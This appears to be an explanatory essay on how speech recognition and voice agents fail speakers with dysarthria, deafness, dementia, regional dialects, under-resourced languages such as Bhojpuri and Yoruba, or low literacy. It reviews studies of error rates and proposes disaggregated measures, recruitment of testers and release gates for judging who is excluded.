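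Deaf people disagree about what a synthetic voice should sound like. Atemnkeng, Boudreault and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self*, held focus groups and design sessions with 27 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the United States. Some wanted a voice that kept a Deaf accent, because it is part of who they are. Several did not want their own voice copied, for privacy reasons. One participant would sometimes choose a man's voice because people listen to men more. Atemnkeng and colleagues conclude that voice cloning must serve the user's own aims rather than "correct" deaf speech. A re-speaking app should let its user pick the voice and change it from one situation to the next.

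The clear voice also creates a risk, because it can pronounce a wrong word as clearly as a right one. Some errors don't matter once the phone speaks, since "I scream" sounds the same as "ice cream". But if the recogniser writes the wrong medicine, the listener has no reason to doubt it. Condado listens to the synthetic voice and repeats himself when it gets something wrong. A deaf speaker may not be able to check it that way, and many of Atemnkeng's participants wanted to see what the voice would convey. Showing the text before the phone speaks would let them catch a wrong word, but would make the pause in the conversation longer.

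## Languages, dialects and users who do not read

Two of Muller and colleagues' attempts in Hungarian suggest that adapting a recogniser to one voice does little good if the underlying model handles the language very poorly. A product's list of supported languages is a poor guide to how well it handles them, because companies can mean very different things by "supported". The word may mean only that the recogniser produces some sort of transcript in the language. It may mean that the recogniser works for everyday speakers, including people with a village accent and a cheap phone. Or it may mean that a person can do the whole task in the language, including understanding the spoken reply.

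### Support for Bhojpuri

People in at least five Indian states speak Bhojpuri, which is related to Hindi and shares much of its vocabulary. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recognisers on unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages. At least 13 of them produced transcripts of the Bhojpuri recordings, so they support the language in the loosest sense. Where a product had no Bhojpuri setting, the researchers asked for Bhojpuri in a prompt or used Hindi instead. The table shows the WER for six of the systems, scored leniently by accepting any valid spelling of a word.

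| System | WER, Hindi | WER, Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 18.4% |
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 20.9% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7% | 23.5% |
| Meta OmniASR 7B | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 49.0% |

Bhogale and colleagues treat a 20% error rate as a rough limit for practical use. Only Gemini 3 Pro stayed below that limit in Bhojpuri, and it still made three times as many errors as in Hindi.

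Most of these speakers came from a large online community, so they were used to phones and apps. Joshi, George and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Every Voice*, recorded rural women in three districts of Uttar Pradesh, some of whom had little or no schooling. The team trained its own recogniser and tested it on about an hour of speech from 51 women on health, farming, government schemes and money. The best version had a WER of 29.1%, compared with 15% for Hindi on a different test.

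Nobody seems to have published a test of a complete task in Bhojpuri. Spoken replies could also be a problem. The speech synthesiser that Joshi and colleagues used was trained on 11 Indian languages but not Bhojpuri, for lack of recordings. They used it only to generate training data for a speech recogniser, where an odd pronunciation does little harm, but pronunciation matters more when a mother needs to hear the date of a vaccination. A company could therefore truthfully list Bhojpuri as supported even if its system misrecognised every fifth word a farmer said and answered her in Hindi.

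### Why some languages lag behind

The most obvious cause is a shortage of recordings. Six public collections that Joshi and colleagues compared hold about 5,300 transcribed hours of Hindi and 83 of Bhojpuri. More money alone would not close the gap quickly. Rural women were wary of strangers with microphones, so the team worked through local health workers the women already trusted. Few participants had a smartphone, and poor connections forced the team to move sessions to village health centres. Transcription was even slower, as a transcriber typically finished 20 minutes of speech in a working day and a second person needed another day to check 20 to 40 minutes.

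Synthetic speech helped a little. The researchers generated 100 hours of Bhojpuri using 25 to 30 seconds of speech from each of 100 women. Together with similar synthetic Hindi and some existing Hindi recordings, this cut WER from 33.8% to 29.1%.

The transcribers also had to agree on how to spell Bhojpuri, because no guidelines existed. Unsettled spelling makes error rates hard to interpret even in a large language. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) tested five recognisers on spoken answers in Hindi and found WERs of 83 to 101% under ordinary scoring. When a language model discounted differences that left the meaning unchanged or sounded nearly the same, the WERs were 6 to 13%. The recogniser with the lowest ordinary WER had the second-highest under the lenient score. "Laxmi" and "Lakshmi" are the same name, but a rule that forgives similar sounds could also excuse the wrong name.

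In Yoruba, a tone language, *igba* without its tone marks can mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg" (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026, *AfriSwitch*). Developers often strip such marks before scoring, which gives a recogniser credit for a word it has not identified. Keeping them can make a transcript look worse than it is. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a word error rate of 78.8% for Yoruba, although only 30.5% of characters were wrong. The error rate was 15.1% when the paper scored the individual properties that make up each sound, such as whether the lips are rounded. A Yoruba reader might make sense of such a transcript, but software that has to look up a name or read the text aloud would have much more trouble.

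People also mix languages. Ashungafac and colleagues collected 61 hours of conversation from YouTube and podcasts in 16 African languages and varieties, choosing recordings in which speakers switched into another language, usually English. In the Swahili recordings, speakers switched about ten times per utterance. The best of five systems had an average word error rate of 36%, and no system got below 24% in any language, even though the researchers told each system the main language of every recording. One typical error was leaving out the English phrases.

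The winning system, Sahara V2.5, comes from Intron Health, where the three researchers work. Its predecessor, Sahara V2, came last of the five, with an average of 60%. In *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), an earlier test by the same team, Sahara V2 was the best of five, with an average of 24%. A buyer who relied on that earlier test would have badly misjudged how well Sahara V2 handles mixed speech.

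Test sets of people reading aloud can mislead in the same way. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Omnilingual recogniser on read sentences and on people describing pictures in their own words. WER was 15.9% on read speech and 34.1% on picture descriptions in Amharic, and 12.1% and 35.3% in Lingala. But in Luganda WER was higher on read speech, at 41.6% against 31.9%, so the style of speech can't be the whole explanation. Olufemi and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the read sentences. Awobade and colleagues suspect something similar where recognisers did better on spontaneous Swahili than on read Swahili. A low error rate may mean only that the developer trained the model on recordings similar to those in the test.

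### What large multilingual models can do

The same Omnilingual model had a WER of 85% on the Luganda in *AfriSwitch*. Its developers list Luganda among more than 1,600 languages, and published results for Luganda include 32%, 42% and 85%.

*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 52 open models and 39 African languages. The 11 best-ranked models all came from Meta's Omnilingual and MMS families, with median WERs from 32% to 54%. The twelfth had a WER of 96%. Nineteen of the 52 models were trained only on English and could not be expected to do well, but developers still have very few models to start from.

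Many products use Whisper, but its large-v3 version officially supports only four of the 19 languages that Olufemi and colleagues tested. Its word error rate on those four ranged from 78% to 117%, so its support for them is nominal.

Even the best models in *PazaBench* got about a third of words wrong, though only a tenth of characters. That is too inaccurate for dictating a letter, but it might be enough to tell "yes" from "no" or to pick out one of five expected answers. A service that asks narrow questions can therefore work in a language where dictation can't.

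Further training on the target language greatly reduces errors. Olufemi and colleagues trained a smaller model further on spontaneous speech, and its average WER across their 19 languages was 32%, compared with 52% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Luganda fell to 11%, which is good enough for many uses, but Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, stayed at 69%. Training on the other 18 languages could not replace recordings of the language itself. One shared model for all 19 languages was only about one point worse than 19 separate models, so speakers of a small language need not wait for a separate product.

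The most accurate model is poorly suited to the phones its users own. On a single processor thread, it ran four to five times slower than real time and needed 10.5 gigabytes of memory. A simpler version, with a word error rate of 35%, ran about four times faster than real time and needed 3.2 gigabytes. For someone with a cheap phone and a weak connection, the simpler version may be the only one that works.

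### Accents and dialects

Speech recognition can also be less accurate for some speakers of a well-served language. The best-known evidence is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, a 2020 study led by Allison Koenecke that tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the services got about 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans, and the gap was widest for speakers who used the most features of African American English. Dialect may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups came from separate collections of interviews. A later paper, *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, argued that differences in recording also affected accuracy.

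*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) describes a comparison of speech recognition error rates within one region, the Pacific Northwest. Error rates were lowest for white speakers, then rose for African American, Yakama (a Native American people) and Chicano speakers, in that order. The paper also cites work showing that recognisers misread or drop the "be" in African American English sentences such as "she be working", which means that she usually works.

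The services in the 2020 study have changed since, but newer tests still find large gaps. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tested recognisers on English spoken with African accents. Average WERs were as low as 12 to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan speakers, but above 25% on many systems for West and North African speakers. Most systems had WERs above 40% on numbers, African names and spoken financial commands.

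Bhogale and colleagues mapped error rates by district in India and found that they ranged from about 4% to 44%. Much of that variation comes from differences between languages, since the worst districts are in places such as Kerala, where few people speak Hindi. Chhattisgarhi-speaking migrants in Tamil Nadu had word error rates of 55 to 65%, even with leading systems. Differences by sex, age and income were small, so a company that checked only those would have missed the people it served worst.

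The τ-Voice benchmark (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) measures how a customer's accent affects a voice agent's ability to complete a task. A simulated customer phones a shop to return or exchange something, and the agent passes only if the shop's database ends up in the correct state. The customer has one of two American voices in the baseline and one of five others in the accent test: an American woman in her eighties, a Bengali man from Dhaka, a woman from Sichuan, a French-speaking Senegalese man or a woman from Maharashtra in India. All the voices are synthetic and speak English.

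| Share of 114 retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American voices | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Diverse voices | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |

On average, the other voices lowered scores more than background noise (4 points) or interruptions (7 points) did. With 114 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so xAI's 18-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, OpenAI's 11-point fall might be, and Google's steady score is weak evidence that accents don't affect its system. The voices differed in more than accent. The instructions to the speech synthesiser made the man from Dhaka sound slow, distracted and far from the microphone, and gave the woman from Maharashtra a faint background hum. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative rather than definitive, because a synthetic accent may not resemble how anybody speaks.

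More usefully, they report that agents often got stuck at the identity check, which the rest of the call depended on, because they could not take down a name or an e-mail address even when the caller spelled it out. A caller whose name is unfamiliar to the recogniser may never get past this check.

### Changing one's accent for a machine

Many people change how they talk when a voice system fails to understand them. Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 speakers of under-served varieties of American English in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When a system failed, 83% repeated themselves. In Atlanta, 58% changed how they spoke. At the other three sites, about seven in ten slowed down or spoke louder, and across all four sites a quarter imitated the assistant's speech. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. Half said they stopped using the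 technology, but everyone in the sample reported using it regularly, so some must have meant that they gave up on a particular request or device.

The survey has no comparison group. Speakers of the dominant dialect also repeat themselves to their phones, so the 83% can't all be due to dialect. What people said about themselves is clearer evidence of harm. A Navajo speaker in Tucson always wondered what they had done wrong, while knowing that the fault wasn't theirs. A participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

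A reasonable reply is that people often adapt their speech to one another. They slow down for a non-native speaker, or drift towards a friend's accent out of affection or as a joke. Linguists call this accommodation, and few people consider it harmful. If users only have to say "set a timer" slightly more slowly, that seems fair.

But adjustment between people usually goes both ways. Lobo learned to follow Condado's speech over years of conversation, whereas a recogniser that never learns from its user leaves the user to do all the adjusting on every call. People also choose when to accommodate a friend, while the survey participants were doing it to get a basic function to work. Liang and Wassink cite research in which switching between dialects takes mental effort, at least in communities that use one dialect at home and another in public. They did not measure that effort with voice assistants,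 so its size is unknown. The reply also assumes that the speaker has another accent to use, but a woman who speaks only Bhojpuri cannot switch to standard Hindi for the bank.

Three-quarters of the speakers surveyed said they would record samples of their voices to improve recognition, so a shortage of volunteers does not excuse poor recognition, at least for these dialects.

### People who do not read

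About 739 million adults lack basic literacy, and two-thirds of them are women, according to UNESCO figures cited in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026). The typed or captioned alternatives that help deaf users do not help these adults, and voice may be their only practical way to use a service alone. *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025) reports that low-income adults consistently rejected text-only designs and wanted voice first, supported by clear visual cues.

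The simplest voice services don't use speech recognition. Kilkari, an Indian programme that phones pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health messages, has reached more than 10 million subscribers. Services that need a reply can use speech or the keypad, and the evidence on which works better is mixed. Dalmia and colleagues cite a 2010 field study of a phone forum for Indian farmers, in which people preferred pressing keys to low-quality speech recognition. They also cite a 2009 study in which a carefully designed speech system worked better than an equivalent keypad menu for both literate and less literate users. Differences in how well the recognisers worked could explain both results, and the keypad may still be the better choice for speakers of languages that speech recognition handles poorly.

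Maurya compared six ways of asking 315 women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar the same ten questions, some about periods and contraception. None of the women had a degree, and 38% had no formal schooling.

| Method | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Volunteer reads a paper form aloud | 46% |
| Web form, with optional audio | 51% |
| Spoken questions on a web page, answers by tapping | 68% |
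| Automated phone call in standard Hindi | 74% |
| Phone call with respectful address, slower speech and reminders that she may skip questions | 83% |
| The same, with local dialect, a female voice and small sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

The paper form did worst even though a volunteer read it aloud, so literacy alone can't explain the result. Many women may have preferred to discuss contraception with a machine rather than a neighbour. Voice might have a smaller advantage in a survey about crops.

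The design also allows other explanations. Maurya did not assign the methods at random, and only three or four volunteers ran each one, so one persuasive volunteer could shift a score. The last step added dialect, voice and listening sounds together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The study counted answers without checking whether the system had understood them.

Local people helped shape the voices. Each volunteer consulted three ASHA workers, the community health workers who visit families in Indian villages. The ASHA workers listened to five synthetic Hindi voices, picked the one closest to local speech and supplied the forms of address that a polite stranger would use. Consulting them costs little, and a company in another country could not have guessed their answers.

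Pictures and a chance to review recordings also help. *ELR-1000* (2025) describes Karya, an app that rural people with little schooling used to document their cooking in endangered languages. It guides them with icons and spoken instructions in local languages, lets them check a recording before sending it, and works offline. Pictures with spoken labels would also help people who can neither read nor speak clearly, for whom most of the usual alternatives fail.

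Dalmia and colleagues are piloting a phone agent in rural Maharashtra that enrols Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme. It asks one question at a time, and ordinary rules, not a language model, check each answer and choose the next question. The language model they selected filled in every field correctly from perfect transcripts, but only 92.5% of fields from transcripts of real recordings. If errors were spread randomly across eight answers, only about half of the forms would be entirely correct. For the test, five women recorded scripted, well-formed sentences, whereas real callers hesitate and correct themselves, although the district names were deliberately hard.

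If the agent records the wrong month of pregnancy, a mother could get the wrong advice, so the phone line needs safety tests as well as an average score. The agent also ends the call if it can't get a valid district or date of birth after a few tries. The callers most likely to miss enrolment this way are those whose speech the recogniser handles worst, and they can't fill in a paper form instead. The agent should transfer them to the health workers who enrolled mothers before it existed.

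## How to find out who is being excluded

When the phone agent for mothers in Maharashtra can't get a valid district name, it ends the call. Counting only completed enrolments leaves these mothers out. Companies usually report accuracy as an average, which also hides the users a system serves poorly.

Suppose 100 people use a speech recogniser equally often. It gets 5% of words wrong for 97 of them and 60% for the other three, so its average WER is 6.65%. Wenzel and colleagues use a similar figure, 7%, as an example of a "good" average that can hide much higher rates for some people. If two of the three worst-served users give up, the average for the remaining 98 falls to about 5.6%, and the recogniser seems to have improved. The average would fall less, to 5.75%, if all three kept using it and the developer halved their error rate.

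Disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for each group or speaker instead of as one average. It would reveal the 60%, but only while at least one of the three is still there to measure.

The problem can also get worse over time if the developer keeps training the recogniser on its current users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models users who are more likely to leave when a system makes more errors for them. As a badly served group shrinks, it counts for less in the average error that training tries to lower, so a system that starts out fair can become unfair. The paper proposes controlling the error rate of the worst-served group. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) adds that equal error rates keep the groups in proportion when errors drive people away. Equal word error rates won't retain people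 who leave because the system cuts them off.

These results are mathematical, and how well they apply to voice products depends on how readily people leave and whether they come back. Liang and Wassink cite research in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much work or worry said they would never return. So if a developer later fixes the recogniser, the people it failed may already have left and not notice the improvement.

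### What usage logs leave out

A usage log starts when the device wakes up. If a smart speaker doesn't recognise the wake word when someone says it, the log may contain no record of that person. The same is true of someone who returned the speaker last year or never bought one.

Some of these missing people could use the product well. In the Gallaudet study, *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, one participant was surprised that Alexa understood them and said, "I could have been doing this all along". For some other participants, Alexa misrecognised every word. Before the study, a log could not have distinguished a deaf person who wrongly assumed that Alexa would fail from one who had tried it and found that it did.

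Logs can also record a failure as a success. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 22% of people sometimes asked someone else to operate the device when it failed to understand them. If a daughter repeats her father's request, the log shows a completed request from that household. At the three sites where the survey listed doing the task by hand as an answer, 69% said they did so, which leaves at most an unfinished request in the log.

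Surveys can also miss people who have given up on voice technology completely. All of Liang and Wassink's participants, for example, used it regularly. To find people who have given up, a company has to ask customers who use other channels, or people who own the device but never talk to it.

### Eight services and eight speakers

A 2026 study by Alsayegh and Masood is a good example of what an average can hide. They tested eight commercial services on 17 and 18 September 2025, using recordings from TORGO, a public collection of North American English. The eight speakers had dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy (five people) or ALS (three). The researchers used 732 of the 3,154 recordings, and most of those they dropped had only one or two words. Each service ran with its default settings and had no earlier recordings of the speaker. The table gives the average WER, with each recording's WER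 capped at 100%.

| Service | Mild (2 speakers) | Moderate (2 speakers) | Severe (4 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
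| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o was the best service for mild dysarthria, but AssemblyAI made fewer errors on severe dysarthria. A buyer who tested only people with mild dysarthria would have chosen the wrong service for the people who needed the most help. GPT-4o's average error rate over all 732 recordings was about 30%, but its rates were 24% or less for the four speakers with mild or moderate dysarthria and 48% or more for the four with severe dysarthria.

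Averages for each severity level also hide large differences between speakers. Across the services, the average WER was 49% for one speaker with severe dysarthria and 78% for another. Results also varied by sentence. For severe dysarthria, the services transcribed about 10% of recordings perfectly and had a WER of 100% or more on 28%. The average WER of 50 to 70% doesn't show that a person in this group can't predict whether the next request will work.

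The researchers also tried adding an instruction to the four general-purpose language models. The longest version explained that the speech was dysarthric, asked for a verbatim English transcript, and told the model not to guess unclear words. The second left out the sentence about guessing, and the third only asked for the transcript. On severe dysarthria, the three versions helped about equally, cutting GPT-4o's WER by 5.5 to 7.2 points and GPT-4o Mini's by about 11. With the longest version, WER fell for each of the four speakers.

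Most of the gain came from keeping the models in English. Without an instruction, GPT-4o answered in another language for 38 of the 284 recordings of severe dysarthria, and GPT-4o Mini for 54. For example, "Usually minus several buttons" became something that looks like Welsh. With any of the instructions, neither model did this more than 11 times. The Gemini models rarely had this problem, and the instructions didn't help them consistently. The longest instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER on moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%. Alsayegh and Masood therefore recommend such instructions only for severe dysarthria and for models that drift into other languages. A developer who tested an instruction on one model and applied it to all of them could make transcription worse for some users.

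Scores based on meaning added little to the comparison. BERTScore had a rank correlation of −0.95 with WER across all the transcripts, so it would have picked out much the same failures. Only 23 of the 1,857 transcripts with at least half the words wrong had a BERTScore of 70 or more, which means they probably kept much of what the person had said. The other 99% would have counted as failures on either measure.

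Capping the error rates also lowered the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,000 words for an eight-word sentence. Without the cap, that transcript would have raised the model's average error rate for severe dysarthria by about 175 percentage points. But the cap gives a runaway transcript like this the same score as one that gets every word wrong, so developers should count runaway transcripts separately.

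This study is a useful warning but a poor basis for choosing a product today. Its figures for severe dysarthria come from only four speakers, so they are very uncertain, and the severity labels came with the recordings instead of from a standard clinical assessment. The speakers wore headset microphones in a laboratory. The researchers dropped short recordings, which removed commands such as "stop" that people often use with smart speakers. Nobody asked the speakers what error rates they would accept, and the researchers point out that a WER of 30% might delight one person and frustrate another.

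OpenAI released GPT-Live and GPT-Transcribe after the test, so the study can't show how they handle these voices. Repeating the test on newer models could give misleadingly good results, because TORGO has been public for years and the models may have been trained on its recordings.

### Commands read aloud by people with dementia

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* tested the small and medium versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older Americans reading Alexa commands aloud over a video call. The average word error rate was about 12% for the 30 people with normal cognition, 14% for the 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 32% for the 25 with dementia. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The higher error rate for people with dementia remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, race, education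 and experience with voice assistants.

The gap also depended on the command. The models recognised people with dementia especially badly when they gave commands that control devices, such as "turn the bedroom light on", but about as well as everyone else when they set reminders. Quieter speech was among the features linked to more errors, so a system could help some people by turning up the microphone or showing that it is listening. The medium model narrowed the gap, which suggests that larger models might narrow it further. The researchers chose models small enough to run on a laptop and did not measure how well Alexa itself recognised the speakers.

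The recordings came from the Alexa app, so a command that failed to wake the device probably left nothing to analyse. The researchers removed four people with severe impairment, who struggled to read the commands, and the two people with dementia who struggled with the wake word. They also kept only recordings that matched the script. These choices make sense in a study of transcription, but together they remove many of the worst failures. A real user would also have to remember the command instead of reading it. The 32% is therefore probably too low for these models in daily use, as the researchers acknowledge.

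### Measures that follow the user

Wenzel and colleagues organised a workshop on such problems at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. Participants in an earlier workshop had named measurement as the main gap in research on accessible speech technology. In their proposal for the 2026 workshop, Wenzel and colleagues suggest several alternatives to word error rate (WER), including how many attempts a request takes and how often people give up, and note that no systematic set of such measures is widely used.

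The measures below follow a person through a task, so they can detect problems that a transcript can't.

| Measure | Definition | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Share of tasks that end in the right result | Check the result, such as the entry in a database | Counts a task as done even if a relative did half of it |
| Cut-off rate | Share of requests in which the system stops listening or replies too early | Record the session with a separate microphone | The system's own recording may end at the cut-off |
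| Tries to success | Number of attempts before a request works | Count all attempts at the same request | People who never succeed have no number |
| Abandonment | Share of people who give up on a task or on the product | Note it during tests and contact people again months later | Testers may persist longer than customers would |
| Time | Time from the first attempt to the end of the task | Time each task and note how it ended | Giving up early lowers the average |
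| Effort | How tiring or stressful the task was | Ask after each task | People used to failure may rate a hard task as normal |
| Reliance on others | Share of tasks in which somebody else speaks, repeats or presses something | Visit homes, or ask both the user and the helper | People may not mention help that they take for granted |

These measures have to be read together, and time is the clearest example. Suppose ten callers with typical speech all order a taxi in 60 seconds. Of ten callers with dysarthria, four succeed after 90 seconds and six give up after 30. The second group's average is 54 seconds, so the phone line seems faster for callers with dysarthria even though most of them gave up. *Just Like This* (2026), a study in which people tried to get a computer to reproduce animations such as a waving flag, avoids this mistake by recording whether each attempt finished, ran out of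 time or ended when the person gave up. It interprets time and the number of words spoken alongside that outcome.

The average number of tries to success has the same weakness, because it counts only requests that eventually work. If half of someone's requests work on the first try and the other half never work, the average is one, which looks perfect. A table avoids this problem if it shows how many requests worked on the first, second and third tries and how many never worked.

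To measure task completion, voice products need both the user's judgment and a separate check of the result. In *Just Like This*, participants declared that they had finished, and the researchers separately measured how close the animation was to the target. A caller may hang up satisfied although the agent has booked the wrong day. Another may get the right booking but call again because the confirmation was hard to hear. The check should cover the details of an action as well as the choice of action. One system that Negi and colleagues examined scored 82.5% for choosing the right tools, such as the function that makes a booking, but only 33.0% for calling them with exactly the right details.

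Effort is the hardest to measure, because the measurement relies on what people say about themselves. The Gallaudet researchers offered their usability questionnaire in a tested American Sign Language translation, since some of the English wording can confuse deaf people whose first language is not English. Even then, their questionnaires gave conflicting results for participants' own speech. The usability score for speech predicted a recommendation score of −36, but the actual score was −5. Some participants had just discovered that Alexa could understand them, and their excitement may have outweighed the awkwardness of using it.

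In Liang and Wassink's survey, 37% of people said that using voice technology took physical effort, and some blamed themselves when it failed. People who blame themselves may still give the system a good rating, so asking "How many times did you have to say that?" is likely to get a more useful answer than "Did the system understand you?"

Testing whether people can complete tasks can miss some of the harm. Teleki and colleagues cite a study in which transcript errors led readers to think less of the speaker and of what they had said. A tester may complete every task with a captioning tool and still lose the respect of colleagues who read the captions. To measure this, researchers also have to ask the people that users communicate with.

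### How many testers, and who they are

The sample size in a test of exclusion should be the number of speakers, not recordings, because recordings of the same person tend to fail in the same way. Alsayegh and Masood had 284 recordings of severe dysarthria. Treating these as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 56% for AssemblyAI's word error rate. But the recordings came from four people, and an interval based on each person's average runs from about 32% to 71%. Adding a thousand recordings of the same four people would hardly narrow that interval.

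A small test with no failures is also weak evidence that a system rarely fails. If a phone line fails one caller in ten, a random group of 30 testers has a 4% chance of including none of those callers (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). If the line fails one caller in twenty, the chance is 21%. When 30 testers have no failures, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 12%. Lowering the upper end to 1% would take about 370 testers without a failure.

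Random sampling can also miss small groups. If 3% of customers have speech that the system can't recognise, a random group of 30 customers has a 40% chance of including none of them. A company therefore has to deliberately recruit these customers and report their results separately, because they will make up a larger share of the test group than of its customers.

Who a company finds depends on where it looks. Speech therapists can reach people with a diagnosis, but not someone who has always spoken unclearly and never seen a therapist. Online advertisements are more likely to reach people who are comfortable with technology. Liang and Wassink advertised online and put up flyers in laundromats, grocery stores and churches, and let people answer questions in person or on the web. But their Miami Beach participants were students and staff at one university, with an average age of 23, so the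 results provide little information about older people there.

A person's speech can vary from day to day and with tiredness, so testers should take part on more than one day, at times they choose. Some sessions should be late in the day if that is when they get tired. If possible, testers should use their own phone or speaker at home.

Disabled testers should be paid for their work, as engineers are, though companies sometimes ask them to volunteer because the results will help them. Pay should cover the whole session, however many tasks a person completes, so that slow speakers don't earn less per hour than fast ones. It should also cover travel and the time of an interpreter or helper. In some countries, extra income can affect disability benefits, and testers need to know this before they agree.

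Disabled people should also design the test. Several organisers of the CHI workshop use AAC, stutter or are deaf, and they can point out failures that other researchers would not think to count. People who stutter and people with aphasia can want opposite things from a transcript, so neither a company nor a researcher can choose the right reference text for them. Liang and Wassink took their questionnaire to a Black community advisory board in Seattle, which commented on its wording and what the project would do for the community.

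Such advisers can also improve the procedure. In the Gallaudet study, one participant said the consent form had not made clear what the human re-speaker would do, and several were unsure whose speech Alexa was hearing. Participants may also have been reluctant to criticise the re-speaking because the researcher who did it then interviewed them. Someone else could have done the interviews.

Synthetic voices are cheap and don't tire, so many developers test with them instead of people. Negi and colleagues found that only 5 of 21 benchmarks that test whether an agent achieves the right result use real human speech. Ten of the 13 that check the actual outcome rely on a simulated caller or setting. These tests are good for checking whether an update has broken something, but they are a poor way to find out who is excluded, because a synthetic voice can't reproduce speech that its makers have never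 recorded, and a simulated caller doesn't get embarrassed, lose track or ask a neighbour to phone instead. Developers can use real recordings to check whether the simulation is realistic. For example, if a recogniser's WER is 20% on a synthetic voice with "severe dysarthria" and 50% on real speakers with the condition, the simulation is too easy.

### Deciding whether to release

After testing, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough. Suppose a health service tests an automated phone line for reordering medicines. Callers complete 95% of calls overall, but callers with severe dysarthria complete only 40% of theirs. In one of 200 test calls, the line orders the wrong medicine.

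The line passes if the average must be at least 90%, but fails if every group must reach 80%, because callers with severe dysarthria fall below that. If the developers then added a keypad option that raised that group's figure to 85%, the line would pass both rules. Neither rule takes account of the wrong medicine.

A third approach is to set separate pass-or-fail tests, so that a good result in one area can't make up for a failure in another. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes this for health services. Before testing, the organisation states what the system is for, and clinicians decide which failures would be critical. The tests cover six areas, including whether the system recognises medically important words, whether patients understand its spoken answers, and whether it can pass an urgent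 case to a person. In Hussein's invented example, a Somali-language system that follows up patients after surgery performs well on average but misses a warning sign, which could be enough to stop its release.

Hussein acknowledges that the proposal is untested. It sensibly sets no universal thresholds, because a wrong song matters less than a wrong dose. But this leaves an organisation free to set gates that it already knows it can pass, so patients who will depend on the system should help choose the gates before anyone sees the results. Gates can also block good products by chance. If a product meets six standards and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the product will fail at least one gate 26% of the time. The solution is to have few gates, keep them for serious failures, and repeat any test that a product narrowly fails.

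A worst-group rule has the same problem when groups are small. Suppose a system fails 10% of people in each of ten groups, and the company tests 20 people from each. There is a 76% chance that the system will fail at least four of the 20 people tested, or 20%, in one or more groups. The company would then spend money on a group no worse off than the others. It should treat a bad result for a small group as a reason to test more people from that group quickly.

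A combination is probably best. Gates suit failures that could hurt someone or leave them with no way to get help, and a minimum for every group suits ordinary task completion. The average is still useful for comparing two versions of the product, as long as the same people test both.

Teleki and colleagues object to any evaluation that relies on a single number. They point to public leaderboards that rank speech recognisers by their average WER across unrelated test sets, an average that reflects no actual use. They want every average to appear alongside an evaluation in which affected people decide what counts as success. Negi and colleagues propose a reporting standard that also avoids a combined score and requires separate results for timing, recovery from interruptions, and whether the task was done. None of the three published reports they checked against it had measured whether a task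 was still in the right state after an interruption.

### Cost, small groups and privacy

Some of this work is cheap, though companies can object to the cost of doing all of it. Alsayegh and Masood ran their tests in two days with existing recordings and open-source software, and GPT-4o cost about 26 cents per minute of audio. Those tests were enough to show that none of the services they tested was reliable for severe dysarthria.

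Tests with people cost more. Paying 150 people $75 for each of two sessions would cost $22,500, and recruitment and staff time could cost several times that. This is a small part of a national phone line's budget, but a volunteer who has written a free app can't afford it. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* suggests matching the tests to the risk. An agent that recommends treatment would need a randomised trial, while usability tests could be enough for one that handles appointments, and both would need monitoring after release. The volunteer could test the app with five disabled people, publish the results and state which groups haven't tried it.

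However, a voice system that poses little risk to health can still carry a high risk of excluding people. An appointment line gives no medical advice, but a person who can't get past it may never see a doctor.

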